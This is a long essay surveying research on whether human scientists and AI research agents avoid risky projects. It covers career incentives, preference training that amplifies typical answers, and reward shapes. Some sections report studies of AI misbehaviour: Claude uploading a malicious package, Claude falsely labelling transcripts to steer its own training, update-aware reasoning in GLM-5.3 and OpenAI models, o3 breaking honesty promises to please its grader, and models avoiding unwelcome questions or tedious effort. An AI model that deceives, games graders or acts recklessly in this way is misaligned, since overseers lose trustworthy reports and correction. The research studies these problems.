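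Competition seems to explain at least part of the link between high potential and low quality, though important proteins might also be harder to work on. Hill and Stein found that the link was weaker among publicly funded groups whose task was to record a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was highly competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality in the protein database, but generally had to run a whole new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

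The teams' poor execution does not show that they were cautious. They hurried towards the proteins that mattered most, and the study did not measure how many attempts produced no structure at all. It does show that competition can draw scientists to the same problem as well as spread them out, because an important problem attracts rivals even when each would have an easier time elsewhere. The penalty for losing was also milder than the priority rule suggests. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. A scientist who can expect about four-fifths of the citations after coming second has much less reason to leave a crowded approach for an unlikely one.

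## What an AI instance has to lose

Human scientists are still around when their results come in, so one who is beaten to a discovery, or whose laboratory closes, has to live with the consequences. An AI instance usually ends when its task does, so it has much less reason to worry about failure. But developers keep, retrain or replace the model that the instance is a copy of, so the model may have something like a career.

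### The missing pressures

An instance earns no wages, so it cannot lose income when a project fails. Its operator pays for the computing and loses that money when a project fails, but an operator with many projects can spread the loss. The instance resembles the worker with no livelihood at stake in the algebra based on Gross and Bergstrom's model, except that it doesn't receive the value of its discoveries.

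An instance that ends with its task will end whether it chooses project A, the careful measurement, or project B, the odd idea, so job security gives it no reason to prefer A. The scientist on a three-year contract does have a reason, because A carries no risk of losing the post and B carries a 90% risk.

A publication record matters to people because it follows them from one project to the next. A new AI instance remembers nothing of earlier instances' work unless an operator gives it notes from them, and no committee examines its past results before starting it. Customers do look at the model's past results, though. Developers publish test scores, and a model that scores badly may lose users to a competitor.

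Twenty copies of one model have no reason to race each other for priority, though their principals may be racing and can tell them to hurry. Without rivalry, however, the copies may explore fewer approaches. In the earlier example of twenty scientists choosing between two approaches, five chose the less likely one because they wanted to be first, which raised the field's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Twenty copies that each picked the approach most likely to work would all pick the same one, and the chance would stay at 50% unless somebody told them to spread out.

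A scientist also has time for only about ten projects like B in a career. An AI instance may have only hours or days, but an operator can start a hundred instances at once, and some will almost certainly succeed if their attempts are independent. However, copies of one model may well have the same ideas, in which case they are likely to fail together.

### Copied workers

The best-known accounts of workers like this are older than today's language models. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations, software copies of particular people's brains. Many would be "spurs", copies that are made for one short task and then end or retire. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy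 loses little by ending if it cares about its group and knows that near-identical copies will carry on.

That attitude would suit risky research, since the group would gain from a hundred attempts at project B even though most copies would produce nothing.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated firms applies similar reasoning to AI companies. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that worked well, as often as it could afford the computing. This is the strongest version of the case for bold AI researchers. Human employees are cautious largely because their interests conflict with their employer's. An employee whose long shot fails bears a loss that the employer could have spread over many projects. A copy bears no such loss, so the employer can ask it to take the better bet.

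Hanson's emulations still face heavy economic pressure. Copying makes labour so plentiful that wages fall close to the cost of running the software, and most workers are copies of a few very productive people. A spur has no career of its own, but if spurs of one person do poor work, employers will order copies of someone else. Shulman's groups also compete with one another. In both accounts, the career belongs to the line of copies rather than the individual worker, and the line can have a reputation to protect.

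### From no career to no caution

An AI instance has no career to protect, which removes one reason to choose a safe project but doesn't give it a reason to choose a risky one. It also has nothing to gain from success, so its choice has to come from something else, such as its instructions or the habits it acquired in training. Emulated people would bring their own curiosity and ambition to the work. A language model has learned from text by people who had careers, including their advice on choosing feasible projects, and it may reproduce their caution even though their reasons for it don't apply.

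Having nothing to lose can also make a worker careless in ways that have little to do with research risk. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* contrasts people, who learn early that a task is part of a job and a life, with AI agents, whose training usually stops once the task is scored. Its main example is a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude uploaded a malicious package to a real public software repository. Claude had reasoned that this would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then decided they must be simulated.

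The post's explanation is that models give little weight to consequences after the task because training rarely includes them. This is untested. Even if it is right, Claude's recklessness in finishing an assigned task is weak evidence that it would favour projects with a low chance of success. An agent could ignore the damage it does and still choose the project most likely to succeed.

### How training could create a stake

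Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards, and each attempt helps determine which of the model's habits grow stronger. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description of these habits as computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through selection. This selection does not require a motive. If cautious proposals score well, the habit of making them spreads, much as cautious research spreads through students in O'Connor's simulation.

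A model could have a motive to play safe if it reasons about its own training. Suppose a model that tends to propose unusual hypotheses works out that it is in training and that the grader marks such proposals down. It could propose something conventional instead, so that training is less likely to remove the tendency. A junior professor who publishes safe papers until tenure reasons similarly, but the professor will still be there to enjoy the freedom afterwards. The instance will have ended, so only later copies could benefit. The plan might also backfire, because rewarding the conventional proposal would make the model more likely to propose conventional hypotheses in future.

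In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research report reasoning of this general kind in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models, although the tests did not mention training. They call this update-aware reasoning. For example, the model reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers would want, and the examples concern good and bad conduct rather than a choice between safe and risky projects.

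OpenAI describes several varieties of this reasoning in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026), this time during reinforcement learning. Again, the model reasoned this way only sometimes. In one variety, it considered how training might favour one forecast over another. In another, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Forecasting is closer to research than most of the other examples, but a model can skew a forecast without avoiding risky projects.

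An Anthropic experiment, described second-hand in *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, gives better evidence that such considerations can change what a model does. Claude had to label a transcript in which another copy of Claude had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the experimenters told the model that responses with this label would become negative training examples, making similar refusals rarer in later versions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false label 74.4% of the time. When the experimenters reversed the label's effect on training but kept the transcript and correct answer the same, the rate fell to 3.3%.

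The experimenters had told the model exactly how its answer would affect training, and a research agent would seldom know this. The model was also protecting its willingness to refuse instructions, and it might care much less about keeping a taste for odd hypotheses. Even a model that did care would become cautious only if it expected training to punish bold proposals, and the same motive would make it bolder if it expected training to reward them.

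### Siding with the grader

A model can respond to how its work will be scored without considering later versions of itself. It may aim for whatever it predicts the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that aims to satisfy the grader will mostly behave like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

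Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The documents had to describe a conflict between grader and users because, in earlier trials where they described only one authority's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same.

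The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

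| What the model believed | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders prefer finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. Højmark and colleagues mostly compare odds rather than percentages because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

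They found a weaker version of the same trend in harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than early ones, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the model's preference between them changed relatively little over the run. Training that taught another OpenAI model to cheat on tests had a larger effect and raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

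A model like the late version of o3 would probably be sensitive to what it thought a grader of research wanted, which could make it cautious or bold. It would have a reason to propose project A if it believed the grader liked feasible plans with clear milestones, or project B if it believed the grader liked surprises. It might also misjudge what the grader wanted. OpenAI has described how a model can correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions, when the model should refuse them.

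None of the tests offered a choice between a sure result and a long shot, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

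Differences between training runs could explain why one model becomes a reward-seeker and another does not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a general strategy can carry over between different kinds of task.

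Suppose a training run allows 1,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task takes 50 attempts to learn. A general strategy, working out what a grader is checking, takes 500 but helps with every kind of task. If the run contains two kinds of task, the model can learn both tricks in 100 attempts, long before it masters the general strategy. If it contains a hundred kinds, the separate tricks would take 5,000 attempts, more than the run allows, while the general strategy still takes 500.

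The post's argument rests on a toy model that divides an AI's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that do not. Let *p* be the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, *s* their average reward and *h* the average reward of the others. In the simplest version, *p* grows in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*), much like the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. Reward-seeking therefore spreads when it earns a higher average reward, and spreads fastest when about half the attempts already involve it. The toy model also includes practice, which raises *s* and *h*, and lets part of what the AI learns on one task carry over to others.

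In simulations, more varied training favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the more specific skills. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including a sharp division between the two kinds of attempt and the idea that improving at one doesn't help with the other. A reader commented that arithmetic probably carries over well too, without being a form of reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, varied training could teach a research agent to design good experiments, which would help it with both safe and risky projects.

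GLM-5.3 fits the prediction loosely. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced it by applying its previous model's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of tasks. Højmark and Newman guess that its update-aware reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during training, but the cause may be the larger number of tasks rather than their greater variety. The prediction is about which way training pushes a model. It doesn't cover how often the finished model will seek reward or what it will have learned about risk from its graders.

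### What happens to the model

An instance working in a laboratory may never contribute to further training, in which case its choices cannot affect later versions through rewards. The developer may keep the model itself in service for years, retrain it on records of its work or replace it within months. Its habits may persist even after it is replaced. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

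How much a model stands to lose from a failure depends on how many of its instances people judge together. Suppose a drug company tries a model on three projects like B and will switch to a competitor if none succeeds. The model will lose the customer 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the company instead waits for the results of a hundred independent projects, at least one is almost certain to succeed. Individual instances have nothing to lose in either case, but a developer that kept losing customers after three failures might train its next model to prefer project A, which would make every instance of that model cautious.

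## How training on preferences rewards familiar answers

A developer might make a model cautious on purpose, because cautious work keeps customers, but preference training could also make it cautious without anyone intending it. If the people or AI systems that judge the model's answers rate familiar ideas slightly higher than strange ones, training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to give familiar answers.

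### From paired answers to a finished model

A model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as more text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. If a chemist asks it why batteries wear out, it might continue with another question, as if writing an exam. Developers usually first train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changes which of many acceptable answers it tends to give.

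Judges first choose between pairs of answers to the same request. From these choices, the reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a judge would prefer. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins 73% of the time.

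Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and may give high scores to nonsense outside that range, so developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The aim is the highest value of

average reward − *β* × KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the model towards the same goal directly on the judges' choices, without a separate reward model.

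### How a slight preference grows

Psychologists have found that people tend to like and trust text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, build this into the reward by writing it as

*r* = *u* + *α* log *p*

where *u* is how useful the answer really is, *p* is the probability that the original model would give it, and *α* is the strength of the judges' liking for typical text. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.)

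With the penalty in place, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to *p* × *e*^(*r*/*β*). Substituting the formula for *r* turns this into

*p*^(1 + *α*/*β*) × *e*^(*u*/*β*)

Suppose a model has two equally useful ideas about why batteries wear out, and originally proposes the familiar one 60% of the time and the unusual one 40%. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.4⁶ about 0.004, the trained model proposes the familiar idea 92% of the time. Yet the judges' bias would be hard to notice, because by the Bradley–Terry formula they would choose the familiar idea over the unusual one only 55% of the time.

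The effect is much stronger for rare ideas. If the original model proposed an equally useful idea once for every 20 times it proposed the leading one, the trained model would propose it once for every 64 million. A heavier penalty weakens the effect. With *β* at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the 60:40 split becomes 69:31.

Training amplifies judges' other preferences in the same way. Suppose judges choose the safer of two research proposals 55% of the time, for whatever reason, and the original model proposes both equally often. With *β* at 0.1, the trained model would propose the safer one 88% of the time.

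To test whether raters are biased towards typical text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same score for correctness, but tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Familiar answers may also be clearer, though, so some of this apparent bias may be a sensible preference for clear writing.

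The size of the effect on whole ideas is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of a complete answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and the bias applies to their average, *α* for the complete answer is only 0.0057. The exponent is then 1.06, and a 60:40 split becomes about 61:39. So the evidence for the direction of the bias is much better than the evidence that it is large enough to make unusual ideas disappear.

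Separate evidence suggests that small biases in judges' preferences can grow when a reward model is trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to patterns in their training data and reports that the usual training process magnifies them. When pairs in which the answer with the favoured feature lost were added to the data, the average mismatch with human judgements fell by 6.9%, so developers can reduce such biases, but perhaps only slightly.

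### Four effects that resemble caution

Preference training could produce at least four habits that people might call playing safe. Suppose the chemist asks a model to explain the battery problem and suggest what to test.

| Effect | What the chemist would see | How it differs from avoiding risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model supports the chemist's own theory although the data point elsewhere | If the chemist has a wild theory, the model supports that |
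| Consensus answers | The model gives the explanation most specialists accept | Specialists may agree that a long shot is worth trying |
| Low variety | A hundred AI instances suggest the same test | They could all suggest the same strange test |
| Risk aversion | With the odds and payoffs in front of it, the model takes a sure, modest result over a better gamble | None, although the sure result may still be new |

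The typicality formula directly predicts consensus answers and low variety. It predicts sycophancy only if judges also reward agreement, and risk aversion only if judges reward safe choices or if typical text recommends them.

### Questions that models avoid

Sycophancy can also affect which questions a model takes on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and had them choose one to answer. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to give bad news rather than flattering anyone.

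A research agent with this habit might do poor work even if it never lied. If it chose its own experiments, it might put off the one most likely to show that the laboratory's favourite drug doesn't work. That experiment could be cheap and certain to give a clear answer, so research risk wouldn't explain why the agent avoided it.

In another experiment, the same study found a habit closer to idleness. Models chose between a short and a long version of a task, then did the one they chose. They picked the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This habit could recreate the hidden-effort problem from Gross and Bergstrom's model in AI instances.

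The researchers suspect that training on human preferences shifted sycophancy into this less obvious form. They couldn't test this because they had no versions of the models from before that training. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the AI models that labelled the questions often disagreed.

### What scientists prefer

A developer who wanted a model to propose good research could use scientists as judges, but their judgements may reflect the pressures of their own careers. The largest study of scientists' tastes is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). James Evans, a co-author, also worked on the 2019 study of team size.

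Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI-generated hypotheses about their own research. For each preprint, an AI model extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the scientists' hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles that revealed those hypotheses, then had 26 models propose answers to the rest. Each scientist received five AI-generated hypotheses and rated their novelty, their feasibility, their probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The study had 6,749 participants, and removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

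Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Among hypotheses rated by the same person, each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would therefore need to be about 2.6 points more novel to make up for being one point less probable.

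Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Another possible reason is that a true hypothesis is usually worth more than a false one, so even a scientist with no fear of failure would care about probability. To show that scientists were too cautious, the study would have needed to measure how valuable each hypothesis would be if true. Probability mattered most in biology and medicine, which the researchers attribute to the high cost of failed experiments there. That cost also gives funders a reason to be careful, not just scientists who fear losing a grant.

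The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI. More-cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability about the same as other scientists did. Some of the reluctance may therefore have been about the source.

### A reward model with scientists' tastes

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The biology version was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best general-purpose reward model they tested was right 49%, 53% and 55% of the time, close to guessing. For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time.

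This reward model could pass human caution on to an AI researcher, depending on how developers use it. It predicts novelty, feasibility and probability separately and doesn't predict willingness to pursue. If developers combined the three scores with the weights that scientists seem to use, a model trained on the combined score would learn to prefer likely hypotheses to surprising ones. They could instead give novelty more weight, but versions of the reward model trained on novelty alone picked the more feasible hypothesis only 41% to 49% of the time, so a model rewarded mainly for novelty might often propose work that nobody could carry out.

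With the first set of weights, an AI instance could behave as if it had a career to protect. A biologist might give a risky idea a low rating because the laboratory could lose its grant by pursuing it. The reward model would learn the low rating but not the reason for it, and would give similar ideas low scores even when they come from AI instances that don't depend on a grant.

Replacing the scientists with AI judges would not solve the problem. Bao and colleagues had three AI judges use the scientists' rating scale, and no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure (1 would be perfect agreement). The judges gave nearly everything a moderately high score, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two of the judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, with average scores of 7.30 to 6.20 from one and 6.67 to 4.36 from the other. Training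 a model on ratings like these might not discourage bold ideas, but it would do little to teach the model to tell good bold ideas from bad ones.

### Hypotheses that nothing happens

In Bao and colleagues' study, human authors proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect where others expect one, in only 0.8% of papers. All 26 models proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving models more of the paper to read, or access to the web, didn't close the gap.

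Models may propose few null hypotheses because the published record contains few null results. This is a more likely cause than preference training. Judges might find "this has no effect" a disappointing answer, but base models, which have not had preference training, didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses than the trained versions. Some of what looks like caution in a finished model may therefore come from the text it was first trained on.

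### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence of low variety is in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They compared the responses using software that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning, so that texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Using several models at once may therefore add less variety than a principal would expect.

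Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of many responses. Reward models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two good responses was better. The grant panel that receives scores of 10, 9 and 2 for a bold proposal has a similar problem. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so a minority's enthusiasm can easily get lost.

Researchers dispute how similar the responses were. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two metaphors about time will share words and structure even if they express different ideas. Among pairs of responses that did express different ideas, between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much of the measured similarity comes from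 answering the same request. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other.

Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors in the time experiment, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The models strongly favoured one metaphor but could produce others, which matters for research because a principal can ask for them.

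Bao and colleagues compared scientific hypotheses from models and human authors. Hypotheses from models that answer directly were more alike than those from any other group. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a wider range, with no significant difference from the range of the human authors. This is good evidence against the idea that preference training inevitably makes a model's ideas uniform, because developers commonly use it on reasoning models too. But the researchers compared seven different reasoning models in a single round, and a hundred copies of one model might still produce much the same hypotheses as one another.

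People can narrow even a varied set of ideas by choosing the familiar ones. If reasoning models propose ten different hypotheses and scientists pursue only the two most familiar, the published work will be as conventional as before.

### Where variety is lost, and how to recover some of it

Running many AI instances on one problem is less useful when their answers vary little. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated attempts by the same model follow the same lines of thought, which makes rarer but better answers hard to find.

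Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers given after preference training had the same meaning. These results fit the typicality explanation, but *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites another study in which every stage after text prediction reduced variety further. It also mentions a rival explanation called sharpening, in which training concentrates a model on answers it already favours. Sharpening wouldn't require judges to be biased towards familiar text.

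Models can often still produce the lost ideas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can describe a range of answers correctly but fail to produce that range when asked for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues use the first ability by asking for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and in one comparison it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

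The probabilities may matter little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request, and asking for probabilities too reduced this to 87%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

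Asking a model for a longer list of ideas doesn't make it more willing to take risks. The chemist could ask for twenty explanations of the battery problem and get several strange ones, but an agent with the budget for only one test might still choose the most conventional one. Its choice depends on how it weighs a small chance of a large result.

### Risk attitudes before and after training

An early study suggested that training a model to behave well makes it avoid risk. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The model had mostly described itself as risk neutral before the training, but 98% of its responses were risk averse afterwards. It also invested less in hypothetical gambles, and telling it to love risk didn't easily reverse the change. The experiment shows that ethical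 training can have the side effect of changing a model's financial choices. However, it tested only one model, with training data the researchers chose, so commercial preference training may have a different effect.

Comparisons of released models show a much smaller change. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), Wang, Li and Chen gave models a standard questionnaire on risk. In one question, a game-show contestant chooses among $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher total scores mean more tolerance for risk. "Tuned" models are those that developers trained to follow instructions.

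| | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a neutral prompt, the tuned models were slightly more cautious, but all four scores counted as average by the questionnaire's standards. Tuning had a larger effect on how strongly the models responded to the prompt. The tuned Llama model's score moved by about 27 points between the cautious and aggressive prompts, compared with 10 for the base model. Tuning includes more than preference training, so the results don't show that judges' preferences alone caused either change.

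Some aversion to risk seems common in finished models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in average return and in variation. All twelve gave up some return to avoid variation, but the strength of this preference differed nearly fourfold. By the researchers' formula, the least averse model would choose an investment with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with 6% and 10%, while the most averse would choose the second. The researchers did not test the models before preference training, so the aversion could have come from the text the models were first trained on.

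Buchanan and Foster also trained a Llama model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched that attitude. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a written description of a character changed measured risk attitudes far more than training on example choices did. Developers can probably correct a model that is too cautious by default, at least for choices with stated odds.

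Reasoning models again behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the gambling choices of 20 models with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always takes the highest average payoff. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated with that agent's at 0.86 to 1, while those of leading conversational models correlated at below 0.5. A model that chose like this agent would pick project B over the safe project A if it were shown both projects and their odds.

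Researchers rarely know a project's odds in advance, so they have to estimate them from earlier projects. Ge and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. All the leading models then moved away from the highest average payoff, but reasoning models usually moved much less than conversational ones. The experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles, so it may not predict how a model would choose between laboratory projects that take months.

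When Ge and colleagues could compare different versions of an open model, they found that training in mathematical reasoning affected its choices most and that other stages had little effect. Such training usually rewards outcomes, so a model's attitude to risk may depend more on how developers scored its results than on what judges liked.

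## Rewards for results: how their shape sets the appetite for risk

Developers can also reward a model for what its work achieves, whether or not a judge would have liked the idea. These outcome rewards avoid the influence of human taste, but a model can still learn caution from them, because the rule that turns results into rewards determines which risks are worth taking.

### The same project under different rewards

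Suppose the worker with no livelihood at stake, from the algebra based on Gross and Bergstrom's model, always makes a full effort. At risk *r*, its project succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, and a success is worth *r* on average. Suppose also that the value of a success follows an exponential distribution, so small values are common and large ones are rare.

If the reward equals the value of the result, the best choice is again *r* = 1/2. If every success instead earns the same reward, the average reward is proportional to 1 − *r*, which is highest at *r* = 0. Training would then push even a learner with no fear of failure towards projects that always succeed but have no value.

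Now suppose that ten AI instances try independently at the same level of risk, and only the best result counts. If *K* of them succeed, the smallest of the *K* values averages *r*/*K*, the gap between it and the next averages *r*/(*K* − 1), and so on up to a final gap of *r*. The best value therefore averages *r* × *H*ₖ, where *H*ₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* is a harmonic number. With three successes, for example, it averages 1.83*r*. Averaging over all possible numbers of successes gives

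average best value = *r* × E[*H*ₖ] = *r* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*²)/2 + … + (1 − *r*¹⁰)/10]

At *r* = 1/2 this is 0.5 × 2.236 = 1.12. It peaks at about *r* = 0.65, where it is 0.65 × 1.881 = 1.22. At that level of risk, each instance fails about two times in three and its own average result drops from 0.25 to 0.23, but the group does better. With a hundred instances, the best level of risk rises to about 0.78.

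A pass-or-fail reward with a high pass mark doesn't have to produce extreme caution. Suppose a result earns the reward only if it is worth at least *b*. The chance of passing is then (1 − *r*)*e*^(−*b*/*r*), which is highest when the level of risk, *r*, satisfies *r*² = *b*(1 − *r*).

| What earns the reward | Best level of risk | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average value of one attempt | Average best of ten |
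|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Any result worth at least 0.1 | 0.27 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| The value of the result | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Any result worth at least 1 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| The best of ten results | 0.65 | 35% | 0.23 | 1.22 |

A high pass mark would give a model few successes to learn from. With a pass mark of 1, fewer than 8% of attempts earn any reward, even at the best level of risk. The effect of rewarding the best of ten attempts depends on the attempts being independent. If the instances all succeed or fail together, the best level of risk drops back to 1/2.

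### Pass or fail in practice

Many outcome rewards in mathematics and programming are pass or fail and assigned by a program, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, partly because flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests. Pass-or-fail rewards suit exam questions, where one correct answer is as good as another. But correct research results differ enormously in value, and a reward that ignores the difference favours trivial results.

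All-or-nothing rewards can train a model poorly even when only correct answers matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for training a very small model to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in every comparison, even when the test counted only exact matches. Rewards with partial credit did better, possibly because they distinguish between attempts that an exact-match rule would all score zero.

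Pass-or-fail training may also narrow what a model tries. Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an experiment by Yue and colleagues in which the trained model did better than the base model when *k* was small, but the base model overtook it as *k* grew.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which a model loses its alternatives. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones the model missed. They trained a small Qwen model and gave it 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles.

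| | Training step 50 | Training step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeed | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Puzzles solved at least once in 256 attempts | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts | 33.7% | 11.1% |

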